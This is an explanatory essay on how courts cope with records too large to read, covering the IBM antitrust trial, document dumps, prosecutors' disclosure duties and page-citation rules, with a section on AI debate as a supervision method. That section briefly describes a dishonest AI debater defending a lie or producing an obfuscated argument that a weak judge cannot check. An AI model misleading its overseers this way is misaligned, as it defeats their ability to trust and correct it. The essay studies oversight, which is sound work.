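# Adversarial Procedure When the Record Is Too Long to Read: Courts and AI Debate

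## Why can a judge not read everything, and what does that do to decisions?

Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries settle disputes through adversarial procedure. Two opposed parties gather the evidence and argue from it, and a neutral fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened. The judge does not run the investigation, unlike judges in much of continental Europe. This works tolerably well for a dispute about a car crash, but less well when the parties produce more material than any person can read. AI safety researchers have run into a similar difficulty with AI debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides.

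A civil case starts when a plaintiff files a complaint. In discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, each side must then give the other relevant material, including material that hurts its own case, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Most of this material is never used at trial. The parties choose what to present to the fact-finder as testimony or exhibits. That evidence and the filings make up the record, which is everything the court may base its decision on. With small exceptions, a judge may not look for evidence outside the record.

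The burden of proof determines who loses when the fact-finder remains unsure. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that its version is more likely than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a very large case, the party with the burden usually has the most to lose when evidence goes unread, because evidence that the fact-finder never takes in cannot help prove that party's case.

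In principle, adversarial procedure does not need a judge who reads everything, because the judge can rely on the parts of the record that the parties dispute. If one side overstates what a letter proves, the other has every reason to quote the sentence that was left out, and the judge can then look at a single page. But this assumes that the other side has the letter, can pay lawyers to read it closely, notices the sentence, and can get the judge to look at it. A long enough record puts each of those assumptions in doubt.

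### United States v. IBM

The usual example of a case too big for its court is the antitrust suit that the US Justice Department filed on 17 January 1969 against IBM, then the world's largest computer manufacturer. The government accused IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers, where it estimated that IBM took some 70% of annual revenue, and asked the court to break the company up (Wu 2023, *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*).

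Little happened for three years until discovery began in 1972. Over the next two years the parties sent each other about 30 million pages, according to IBM's chief lawyer, Thomas Barr, in Time's *The Case of the Century*. At a minute a page, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read them. Somebody on each side had to search these pages, but nobody expected the judge to read them all, since most never became evidence.

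The trial ran from 19 May 1975 to 1 June 1981 before Judge David Edelstein, who was to decide the case without a jury. The government needed almost three years to present its side, and one witness testified for 78 days. Wu writes that Edelstein allowed a seemingly unlimited number of witnesses to testify for indefinite periods. Edelstein also had lawyers read depositions aloud into the transcript. Hagley Library's archive guide to the case, *U.S. v. IBM, 1969-1982*, notes that they read some of them "to an empty bench", adding to the record while the judge was out of the room.

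Published counts of the record do not quite agree. Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, give more than 104,000 pages of transcript for the whole litigation, while Wu gives 104,000 for the government's presentation alone. Wu also reports that IBM called 856 witnesses and cited 12,280 exhibits. *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn* gives a total of over 950 witnesses for the case, of whom only 87 testified in court and the rest by deposition. If both witness counts are right, about nine in ten of IBM's witnesses reached the judge only on paper. Even if 104,000 pages was the whole transcript, reading it at the same rate of a minute a page would have taken Edelstein a little over ten months of full-time work, with no time for the exhibits or his other cases.

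Edelstein never had to rule on the case. The parties had finished presenting evidence and were due to submit proposed findings of fact, each side's draft of what the judge should conclude. William Baxter, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, asked for time to review the case, and on 8 January 1982 he dropped it as "without merit". Edelstein objected in public and tried to keep the matter open. But court rules let the parties end a case by agreement without the judge's approval, and the appeals court for New York ordered him to stop.

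That order, the Second Circuit's *In Re International Business Machines Corporation* (1982), briefly describes how the case had changed over thirteen years. There had been four changes of administration and dozens of new attorneys, and developments in the industry had made many of the disputed products commercially outmoded. The parties were spending about $100,000 a week to store billions of pages that Edelstein's pretrial orders required them to keep, though nobody had put those pages in evidence or referred to them at trial. The case cost the government as much as $13.4 million, according to Feder's *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (1982).

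The length of the record only partly explains this outcome. Baxter's stated reasons were mainly legal. Other courts had recently ruled for large defendants in similar suits, and he doubted that a victory would survive appeal or lead to a useful remedy. Wu concedes that the government should have had a clearer theory from the start. He also argues that the suit did a great deal of good, because the threat of it pushed IBM to sell software separately from hardware, which made room for an independent software industry. He may well be right, but IBM was reacting to the pending lawsuit, and that effect didn't depend on anyone reading the transcript. The trial never established whether IBM had broken the law.

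### Three ways a large record can defeat a court

In the IBM case, the problems were delay and cost. Even a correct decision is worth little if it arrives after the products are obsolete. This failure is at least easy to see, because no judgment has come.

Two other problems can go unnoticed because the judgment looks normal. One is that nobody finds the decisive item. The Justice Department faced something like this in 1973. Control Data, a rival that was suing IBM, had built a massive database of alleged predatory acts by IBM and its salesmen, which the government hoped to use. Control Data then settled and agreed to hand the database to IBM, which destroyed it at once. Wu reports that the loss set back the government's discovery. A party can similarly hinder its opponent's discovery by handing over a mass of unsorted material, known as a document dump.

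The remaining possibility is that someone finds the item and shows it to the fact-finder, who misjudges how much it matters. That is easy to imagine when the item is one of 12,280 exhibits and the witness who explained it testified four years earlier.

These failures need different remedies, and some of the remedies conflict. Better searching does not help a juror who has the right document but misunderstands it. Giving a judge more time may help them weigh the evidence, but it will also lengthen the delay.

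### What happened when two appeals courts were flooded

Judges have suspected for decades that overload affects their decisions. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1953 that someone who has to search a haystack for a needle will probably decide that "the needle is not worth the search". Two federal appeals judges, Richard Posner and John Gibbons, thought that crowded appeals courts had become more willing to uphold trial judges' rulings. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) collected such remarks and found a way to test them.

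Reversal rates fell over the years as caseloads rose, but the mix of appeals was also changing, and a wave of weak appeals would produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect of workload, Huang needed a burst of extra work unrelated to the cases whose outcomes he measured.

In early 2002 the US Attorney General set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, a tribunal inside the Justice Department. The Board began letting single members uphold deportation orders without giving reasons, and doubled its output. People who lost there could appeal directly to the regional federal appeals courts, which are called circuits. Because of where these people lived, most of the extra appeals went to the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth (the Pacific states and their neighbours). Caseloads rose by more than 40% in those two circuits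 and barely changed elsewhere.

Huang studied civil appeals from late 1997 to late 2005 that came from ordinary trial courts, such as contract, copyright and civil rights cases. He did not include the immigration appeals themselves. He also left out criminal and prisoner cases, because changes in the law during those years could have shifted their outcomes. He counted a case as reversed if the appeals court undid at least part of the trial court's ruling, and he compared reversal trends in the two circuits flooded with immigration appeals and in the other circuits.

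Three years into the surge, reversal rates in the flooded circuits had fallen by about four percentage points, from roughly 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. That means between three and four in every ten reversals had disappeared. The rate stayed about flat in the other circuits. The decline persisted when Huang excluded cases in which a party had no lawyer, and again when he excluded those involving the federal government, whose lawyers might have been busy with immigration work.

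Huang's second episode matters because two flooded courts provide only limited statistical evidence. Between 1996 and 1998, the Second Circuit lost judges until five of its thirteen seats were empty, and reversals fell. The Senate filled four of those seats in the second half of 1998, and reversals went back up. Politics is a poor explanation because the departures and the new appointments both shifted the court towards judges chosen by Democratic presidents, yet reversals fell after the departures and rose after the appointments.

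Time pressure on an appeals court also favours whoever won at trial, because the trial ruling stands unless the court acts. This matters for any overloaded decision-maker. One reason, which Huang quotes from Judge Ruggero Aldisert, is that a reversal requires a researched opinion, which takes time. Judge Patricia Wald thought that too many appeals failed because a lawyer had not raised the right point in the right way at the earlier stage, and that time pressure made judges more inclined to let them fail for that reason.

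Huang cannot say whether the missing reversals would have been correct, and he takes seriously the possibility that they would not have been. An appeals judge's main advantage over a trial judge is time to reflect, and an appeals judge who has lost that advantage may be wise to defer. The data do not include judges' names, and Huang cannot tell from them whether the change came from judges, law clerks, staff attorneys or shorter hearings. He also warns against assuming that a surge of the same size would have the same effect elsewhere. The surge he studied consisted of many separate cases, while IBM was a single case with an enormous record. Applying his result to a case like IBM is therefore an inference, though it seems a fair one because the court has less time for each page in both situations.

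### Jurors and complicated trials

The main evidence on what overload does within a single case comes from research on juries, where laboratory studies and evidence from real courts suggest different conclusions.

Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed people eligible for jury service a videotape of a complex civil trial. Versions of the tape varied in the amount of information, partly through the number of plaintiffs, and in how complicated the witnesses' language was. With more plaintiffs, the viewers put less blame on the defendant, even though the evidence pointed the other way. Complicated language made them worse at telling badly injured plaintiffs from less injured ones when awarding money, though it did not hurt their memory of the evidence. Awards matched the injuries only when there was less information and the language was simpler. This looks like a fairly pure case of the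 weighing failure, since the viewers could recall the facts but did not use them well.

The details vary more between studies than that suggests. In other mock-jury work, adding plaintiffs made a finding against the defendant more likely. Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, gave 120 mock jurors versions of a civil trial. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the experts spoke technically, so technical language does not always get in the way. Horowitz and Bordens (2002), in *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, put 567 people on juries of six or twelve. The six-person juries that took no notes awarded the highest compensation to multiple plaintiffs and the highest punitive damages. Whichever amount was right, it is a concern that awards varied with whether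 jurors took notes.

The participants in these studies watched a tape, and no plaintiff was going to be paid. In *Trial Complexity*, Heuer and Penrod (1994) studied 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges in real state and federal courts. They randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes and whether they could put written questions to witnesses, then sent questionnaires to the judges and jurors afterwards. The judges' answers separated complexity into three components: how complicated the evidence was, how complicated the law was, and how much information there was. None of the three was significantly related to whether the judge agreed with the jury's verdict. Letting jurors ask questions helped them most with complicated evidence and law.

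Other courthouse studies had similar results. In the classic study, Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*, judges and juries agreed almost as often in complex cases as in simple ones, according to a review from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated that work in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, with over 300 criminal trials in four places. Judge and jury agreed in over 70% of them, and complexity explained little of the disagreement. Greene (2021) concludes in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* that complicated cases are difficult for some civil jurors, but that most judges agree with most verdicts.

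This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary trials. Real jurors deliberate, and the Federal Judicial Center's review gives reasons why a group might cope better than one person, such as greater memory and more chances to catch an error. But agreement is a weak test of accuracy, because a judge and jury who heard the same weeks of testimony can overlook the same exhibit and still agree. Heuer and Penrod randomised whether jurors could take notes and ask questions, but they could not randomise how complex a trial was. Their sample of 160 trials will also contain few, if any, on the scale of IBM.

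The two bodies of work may conflict less than they seem to. Heuer and Penrod measured who won, whereas the clearest damage in the 1996 experiment was to a finer judgment, matching sums of money to particular injuries. Overload may plausibly leave the broad outcome unchanged in most cases but impair the parts of a decision that depend on keeping many details apart, though neither study tested this directly.

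### AI debate

People who train AI systems often rely on human judgment. A person compares what the system did with an alternative and says which was better, and training pushes the system towards the preferred behaviour. This fails when the task is too complicated for the person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making two AI systems argue as a way around this problem.

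In AI debate, two systems, the debaters, take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may know far less than either debater, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, in which the system practises against a copy of itself and is rewarded for winning.

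Suppose a debater claims that a 400-page contract lets a customer cancel at any time, and its opponent replies that clause 14 requires ninety days' notice. The judge reads only clause 14. If the first debater answers that a later clause overrides it, the judge reads that clause too. The hope behind the proposal is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because the liar has to keep every follow-up answer consistent with the lie, while an honest opponent only has to point to one place where the lie fails.

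The proposal came with a theoretical argument and a toy experiment. The argument uses an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge with limited time who only inspects an answer can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which contains NP and which computer scientists believe is much larger. In the experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

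Neither result shows whether the hope holds for human judges and real questions, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei treated as a question for experiment. Perfect play is a strong assumption, and it fails if a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument, one known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

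## How is evidence buried by handing over too much?

### How a document dump works

A party that withholds a damaging document can lose its case if the opponent finds out. A document dump is less risky, because the party hands over the damaging document among so many others that the opponent will probably miss it, and can later say truthfully that the opponent had it all along.

Suppose a small hospital sues the maker of a faulty pump and asks for every document about the pump. The maker has one email in which an engineer warned about the fault. Because the request is broad, the maker can answer it with two million pages, including duplicates, brochures and parts lists. It can turn the files into page images, which strips out the searchable text and the metadata (the stored details of who wrote a file, when, and where the company kept it). It can also deliver everything only a few weeks before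 the hospital's lawyers are due to question the engineer. The hospital must then pay people to search the files without knowing that the email exists.

The judge sees almost none of this. The dump hides the email from the hospital's lawyers, and if they miss it, nobody offers it as an exhibit. The fact-finder then decides the case without it, on a record that may be short and look complete. In the IBM trial, by contrast, the parties put too much in front of the judge. Page limits on court filings would not help the hospital.

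### The rules in American civil cases

The main rule against dumping in the US federal courts is Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A party handing over documents must either produce them as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. Unless the request or an agreement specifies the form of electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in another "reasonably usable form".

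The option to produce documents as the business keeps them is less of a loophole than it sounds. A working business has to be able to find its own papers, so an outsider can usually learn a good deal from its filing system about where things are.

Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to relevant material that is "proportional to the needs of the case", so a party can object to an overly broad request instead of handing over everything it owns. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign each discovery request, response and objection, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it has no improper purpose, such as causing delay or needless expense.

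That certification seems to cover a deliberate dump exactly, but the opponent still needs a way to show that the certification was false. In *LKQ v. Kia*, a 2023 patent case about car parts, the court treated Rule 26(g) as the proper way to investigate how an opponent had carried out its search, according to a case-law compendium from The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. The court still denied the plaintiff's motion.

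Penalties under Rule 37 come in stages. A party that receives a bad production first asks the court to order a better one. If the court agrees, it must normally make the other side pay the cost of the motion, including lawyers' fees, unless that side's position was substantially justified or an award would be unjust. The severe penalties in Rule 37(b) apply when a party disobeys an order. The court can then treat disputed facts as proved, bar evidence, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the disobedient party. A party that dumps documents for the first time therefore usually risks little more than paying for the motion and having to redo the production.

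### Two productions that courts rejected

Grewal (2014), in *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. Barrett*, applied Rule 34 to a fairly small document dump. Two related companies, the Ventures, sued James Barrett to establish that three patents he owned were theirs. Barrett asked them to label each document with the request it answered, and they refused. They then sent about 41,000 pages by flash drive and email, with "no custodial index, no table, no information at all". At a minute a page, reading them all would take about four months of full-time work.

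Paul Grewal, a magistrate judge (a federal judge who handles much of the pretrial work), held that the Ventures had taken neither of the options in Rule 34. They had labelled nothing, and they offered no evidence that they ordinarily kept their files in the folders they sent, though they had the burden of proving it. Grewal expected at least to see which employee or which of the two companies each document had come from. The Ventures replied that Barrett had agreed to accept ordinary PDFs and native files (files in their original format). Grewal doubted that he had, and added that an agreement about the form of the files would not have excused the lack of organisation.

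He gave the Ventures 21 days to label the documents or explain where they came from, and to supply searchable text and metadata. But he refused to make them pay Barrett's fees, because Barrett had waited too long to complain and had kept insisting that labelling was always compulsory, though the rule offers an alternative.

Grewal could see from the folders alone that the production broke Rule 34. He did not have to read the 41,000 pages or decide whether the Ventures meant to hide anything. This is a considerable strength of the rule, since it gives a judge with little time something quick to check.

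In *Flynn v. Love*, Michael Flynn, a lawyer representing himself, first offered to let the defendants come and copy everything he had from an earlier lawsuit. The law firm Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) reports that this meant 30 bankers boxes of documents in a storage shed at an unspecified location. Magistrate Judge Carla Baldwin told him to search the boxes himself, organise what he found and say which documents answered which request. He then produced documents, often lumped together in single PDFs of up to 2,625 pages.

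On 16 March 2023 Baldwin described this as a "do it yourself document dump", according to Sidley. She gave Flynn 30 days to do the work properly and ordered him to pay the defendants' fees for the motion. She declined to hold him in contempt, but warned that further failures could lead to the case being dismissed.

She had given a similar warning six weeks earlier, in a separate dispute over documents that Flynn and his fellow plaintiff claimed were protected by attorney-client privilege. Baldwin (2023), in *Flynn et al v. Love*, awarded fees there too and cautioned both men "for the last time" that worse penalties would follow. Some of the conduct behind the March order may have predated that caution. Even so, the defendants had spent well over a year asking the court for help by the time of the March order, and the court still only awarded fees.

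### When a huge production is not a dump

The plaintiffs in *Murphy* received far more pages than Barrett did, but the court gave them no relief. They were suing the head of Minnesota's Department of Human Services on behalf of themselves and others in the same position. On 8 May 2018, the department sent them 169,476 documents totaling 2,599,281 pages. By the plaintiffs' count, this was 72% of everything it had produced, and it arrived 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses. At a page a minute, one person would have needed almost 22 working years to read it all, and the plaintiffs would have needed about 200 full-time readers to finish by the deadline.

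The plaintiffs also had some reason to feel misled. The previous September, the department had told the court that the plaintiffs' search terms would turn up 70,561 documents, and it had already produced 71,680 before the May delivery. The plaintiffs thought only a few thousand more were coming. They asked the court to let them question witnesses again and to stop the department from using much of the May material.

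In *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al* (Thorson, 2018), Magistrate Judge Becky Thorson refused the request. She found no evidence that the department had meant to mix irrelevant documents in with relevant ones. The production appeared to match what the plaintiffs had requested, and a cover letter identified the requests that certain documents answered. The plaintiffs had also fought for documents going back to 2009. The estimate of 70,561 seemed to cover only emails, and the department had offered it to show how burdensome the search would be, not to promise a total. Thorson's advice was to "be careful what you ask for". She thought the department should have given better warning, but that the plaintiffs could have asked how much was coming.

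The court could not impose the severe penalties in any case, because the department had not clearly disobeyed an order. The court's timetable allowed later deliveries and set no date by which production had to be substantially complete.

*Murphy* had nearly every outward sign of a document dump, including the broad request, the enormous volume and the late delivery. But one would expect the same from an agency that had lost several arguments about how much to search and was now complying. The two explanations differ in what the department's lawyers intended, which a judge can rarely see. Thorson acknowledged that courts can impose some penalties without finding bad faith, but she saw nothing here that deserved one.

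Her remaining reason is that the plaintiffs had not named any document they needed to ask a witness about, and had still not reviewed the production by the July hearing. They could reasonably have looked at some of it in two months, especially as the department had sent them a reduced set without duplicates. But a party that has to identify what it missed before it can get relief must first do much of the reading that the dump made impractical.

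### Criminal cases

A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to help because the prosecution has a duty that no civil party has. Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, the prosecution must disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, regardless of the prosecutor's good or bad faith. Many prosecutors try to meet this duty with an open file, which gives the defence access to nearly everything they have collected. Courts disagree about whether evidence somewhere in an enormous open file counts as disclosed.

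Richard Matsch, the judge in the Oklahoma City bombing case, thought it was not enough for prosecutors to open their files to the defence. He said they could not simply tell the defence to "go fish and find what you want" (*United States v. McVeigh*, D. Colo. 1997).

A year later a court in Washington faced the same problem. The government had charged Maria Hsia over a scheme to raise illegal political donations through straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names. It gave her access to 600,000 documents. When she complained that her lawyers could not search them all, it added three notebooks that it said held the relevant ones. Judge Paul Friedman (1998), in *U.S. v. Hsia*, ruled that prosecutors had to identify any evidence they knew of that helped Hsia, and could not argue that she should have found it among the documents herself. He accepted the government's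 assurance that it would comply, but nine years later, in another case, he wrote that the court no longer took such assurances at face value.

The main authority on the other side is a decision in the case of Jeffrey Skilling, former chief executive of the energy company Enron. The government gave him an open file of several hundred million pages. He argued that reading it would have taken "scores of attorneys, working around-the-clock for several years", and that the government had never directed him to a single helpful document. The Fifth Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found no violation of *Brady*. It held that, as a general rule, prosecutors need not point the defence to particular documents among those they have already handed over.

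The court gave considerable weight to what the government had done besides opening the file. The file was electronic and searchable, and the government had prepared indexes and a set of "hot documents" that it thought important to its own case or potentially relevant to Skilling's defence. It had also given him access to databases from earlier Enron litigation. According to *United States v. Causey*, the trial court's 2005 disclosure ruling in the same prosecution, the government said it had also agreed to identify exculpatory material, meaning evidence that tends to clear the accused.

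The Fifth Circuit said it would have ruled differently if prosecutors had padded the file with pointless material, made it unduly hard to use, or included a document they knew to be helpful to the defense and hoped that nobody would find it. It saw no evidence of any of these. The Supreme Court later took up Skilling's case, but it ruled on the fairness of his jury and the scope of a fraud law, as SCOTUSblog's *Skilling v. United States* records, and did not address the open-file ruling.

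The evidence that most troubled the appeals judges was missing from the open file, which held several hundred million pages. Government agents had taken almost 420 pages of handwritten notes while interviewing Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief and a witness against Skilling. One note recorded that Fastow "doesn't think" he had discussed a certain list with Skilling. The government left this remark out of the summaries it gave the defence and never showed that page to the trial judge. It said that the remark concerned another subject and was worth little. The appeals court called the omissions troubling but told Skilling to raise them with the trial court first.

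In *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The government had accused Eghbal Saffarinia, a senior official in a federal watchdog office, of concealing loans on his financial disclosure forms. It gave the defense about 3.5 million pages, with searchable indexes and a binder of key documents. Sullivan gave the government 45 days to identify any evidence it knew of in those pages that would help the defense.

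Some of Sullivan's reasons were particular to the case. Saffarinia's lawyers were working for free, and he had no parallel civil suit to borrow research from. The binder set out the government's case against him, and nobody claimed that it held all the evidence in his favour. But Sullivan also disagreed with the Fifth Circuit on principle. *Brady* makes the prosecutor's good faith irrelevant, so Sullivan did not see why a defendant given a huge open file should have to show bad faith.

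He took another argument from *United States v. Salyer*, the 2010 prosecution of the head of a food company. The prosecutors had spent five years picking out documents that helped to prove guilt. They then told the judge that picking out the ones that helped the defence would be too great a burden, but that the defence could easily do it in a few months. The judge found this meritless and observed that "a duty to disclose may be unfulfilled by disclosing too much" (quoted by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, 2013).

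The *Salyer* argument seems right to me for prosecutors who have read the material, because someone reading an email for signs of guilt will usually also notice signs of innocence. It is weaker for Enron, where nobody had read the several hundred million pages, and the Fifth Circuit may have been correct that the government was no better able to search them than Skilling was.

The rulings suggest that a searchable file, an index and a list of key documents will usually make a very large production acceptable, especially when the list includes documents that help the defence. But in *United States v. Blankenship* (2015), which Sullivan followed, the government had supplied a searchable, indexed database of about four million pages, and the judge still ordered it to mark the helpful evidence it knew of. Such orders are at the trial judge's discretion. Because they cover only evidence that prosecutors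 know of, they give prosecutors an incentive to search less carefully.

### The Fisher review in Britain

England and Wales put more of the sorting on the prosecution. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code of practice, investigators keep the relevant material they gather and list what the prosecution does not plan to use. Prosecutors review that list and must disclose anything on it that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. This guards against dumping, but someone on the prosecution side has to go through every seized phone and laptop.

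The government asked Jonathan Fisher, a senior barrister, to review the system. His report, *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), made 45 recommendations. According to the law firm Peters & Peters' *Disclosure in the digital age* (2025), he found the legal framework sound but its practical application in urgent need of reform. He also rejected giving the defence full access to the prosecution's unfiltered data, which English lawyers call the "keys to the warehouse". That approach is close to an American open file. Full access is most useful to a defendant who can pay for the search, and the experience of Hsia and Saffarinia is a good reason to be wary of it.

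The government replied in July 2026 with the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). It accepted most of Fisher's recommendations and is planning pilot schemes, as LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC Fraud Offences in the Digital Age* (2026) reports. The largest change concerns AI, which investigators and prosecutors may use to find relevant material, flag what may need disclosing and draw up the lists. For the first time, they also have official approval to use it for the first two tasks without a human reviewing the material, according to Peters & Peters. Such use must be "lawful, fair and proportionate", according to a passage of the response quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks parliamentary documents.

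### How well do the rules work?

Dumping is effective because it shifts the work of sorting to the party that knows less about the documents. Rule 34 shifts some of that work back, but the receiving party still has to read the documents, and perfect labelling doesn't make a production of two million pages any shorter.

By 2011 the defendant in *Salyer* had one or two terabytes of material, and the judge wrote that the dispute was about "too much produced, in too many formats". Yet the judge would not make the government contribute to a database for the defence, and recommended that Salyer apply for public defence funding, according to K&L Gates' *Court declines to compel government to contribute to creation of database* (2011).

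A party that dumps documents without sorting them risks handing over some that it had every right to withhold. *Data Dumps* (Nelson and Simek, 2011) describes an insurance case, *Felman*, in which the plaintiffs handed over car manuals, personal photographs and thousands of confidential messages with their lawyers. A software fault may have contributed. The judge held that the plaintiffs had lost the right to keep those messages confidential, and a couple of the messages were very useful to the other side.

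Nobody knows how often document dumps happen or how often they succeed. Published rulings cover only cases in which the recipient noticed a problem, could afford to complain and failed to reach a settlement. The recipient will nearly always notice the volume but may never notice the document buried in it, in which case it has nothing to complain about. Nelson and Simek, who run a legal technology firm, predicted a sharp rise in sanctions, but their evidence was mostly a few rulings and what lawyers had told them.

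John Facciola, in *Let's trash 'data dump' litigation ploys*, is less worried about a missing document. In almost fifty years as a lawyer and magistrate judge, he never saw a single piece of paper decide a case, and he thinks lawyers invite data dumps by asking for "any and all" documents when they need a handful. His advice to make narrow requests is sensible, and the plaintiffs in *Murphy* might have done better to follow it. His experience is less convincing as evidence that little goes missing, because he could only have seen the documents that somebody found.

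Facciola also argues that search software has made the tactic easier to beat. He says software-assisted review is more accurate than lawyers reading by hand, and mentions a study in which lawyers believed they had found most of the relevant documents but had found only a small share. Software makes volume less of an obstacle, which may be why so many of these disputes are about format. A search tool works much better on Grewal's searchable text and metadata than on a 2,625-page PDF with no labels.

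Search software is less help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The judge in *Blankenship* thought the government was far better placed than the defendant to recognise helpful evidence, because it knew what it planned to prove and with which witnesses. Better software on both sides narrows that gap but doesn't close it. A party that relies on software also needs to measure what the search missed, usually by checking a sample of the documents the software set aside.

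## How do courts make the parties do the reading?

After lawyers find the documents that matter, they must present them to a judge who has hundreds of other cases and will read only a small part of what they file. Courts assign most of this work to the parties, who know the evidence best and have the strongest reasons to search it. A party must cite the page that supports its claim, keep its case within a fixed number of words or hours, admit what it cannot honestly dispute, and condense bulky material into summaries that its opponent can check.

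### Pointing to the page

The duty to identify the page is clearest at summary judgment, when a US judge can decide a civil case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A party that says a fact is or is not in dispute must cite particular parts of the record. Lawyers call a reference to an exact page or line a pinpoint citation. Under *Rule 56* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge "need consider only the cited materials" but may look at the rest of the record. The judge may therefore decide the case without considering a document that nobody cited, even if it is in the court's files.

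This happened to a plaintiff named Wan, who lost at summary judgment against Central Transport. She argued on appeal that the trial judge should have considered certain evidence because it was already elsewhere in the record, even though she had neither cited nor submitted it. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, said in 2024 that she had misstated the law.

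Appeals courts treat legal arguments in much the same way. The usual authority is the Seventh Circuit's 1991 ruling in the criminal appeal *United States v. James C. Dunkel*. Prosecutors said that Dunkel had lost one of his objections by raising it in a single paragraph of his brief, without giving reasons. The court wrote that "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs," and agreed that a bare assertion does not preserve a claim, especially in a brief full of other arguments.

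Later judges extended the remark from briefs to evidence, and it appeared in that form in the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social-media users had sued dozens of federal officials for allegedly pressuring platforms such as Facebook into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. A trial judge ordered the officials to stop, and the Fifth Circuit approved a narrower version of the order. The record ran to more than 26,000 pages, which would take nearly eleven weeks to read full-time at a minute a page.

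The justices reversed, six to three, because no plaintiff had shown standing, the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to that platform's later suppression of a particular plaintiff's posts. For most plaintiffs, the dates or platforms did not match. Jill Hines, a health activist from Louisiana, came closest. Facebook had deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had told the official that it had already stopped recommending any health groups, and the exchange did not mention deleting groups.

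Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, drew further links himself. Facebook had decided in the summer of 2021 to stop recommending pages connected to accounts it had removed, and he reasoned that this policy would have applied to Hines's remaining pages. Barrett replied that Hines had never made that argument. She thought it especially important to hold plaintiffs to their burden when the record was so long and the lower courts had not worked out what caused each restriction.

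Alito, by contrast, argued that a court has its own duty to assess standing, and that a 26,000-page record containing numerous facts deserved some scrutiny before the justices rejected the plaintiffs' standing. He too covered only part of the record. One plaintiff with standing is enough, so he looked only at Hines, Facebook, and officials in the White House and the Surgeon General's office.

That is a sensible way for a judge to search a huge record. But when a judge supplies a link that no party has argued, the party it hurts has had no chance to rebut it, and rebuttal is the main protection adversarial procedure offers against a misread document. Barrett's argument is stronger on that point, but her approach is harsh on a plaintiff whose lawyers overlook a good link.

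*Murthy* also shows that a citation guards against error only if someone checks it. The trial judge had found that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. Barrett checked the pages he cited and found nothing about censorship requests. An official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had mentioned a portal for reporting similar problems. The judge had also wrongly said, echoing the plaintiffs' proposed statement of facts, that Facebook agreed to censor posts that did not break its rules. The Fifth Circuit then relied on his findings.

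### Limits on words and hours

Pinpoint citations do not help much if a party makes thousands of them, so courts also limit words and time. In a federal appeal, the main brief can normally contain no more than 13,000 words.

Lawyers can still fit a lot into a brief. In *United States v. Bansal*, two defendants raised about 75 issues, and the government answered with 339 cases, 49 statutes and a book. According to the American Judges Association's *The Unfocused Brief* (2012), Judge Ruggero Aldisert declined to "embark upon a similar adventure" and addressed only the issues that the court thought worth discussing. Limits on each brief also do less to reduce the reading when a case has many parties. Ten defendants convicted together of commodities fraud filed 438 pages of opening briefs in the Seventh Circuit, and the prosecutors asked to respond with 280 pages when the normal limit was 50.

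At trial, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as needless repetition substantially outweigh its value. A judge can therefore turn away a fifth witness who would say what four others have said. But the judge has to guess what each witness would add, while a lawyer who knows the evidence far better insists that this one is essential. A cap on total hours mostly avoids the guessing, because each side then decides which witnesses are worth the time.

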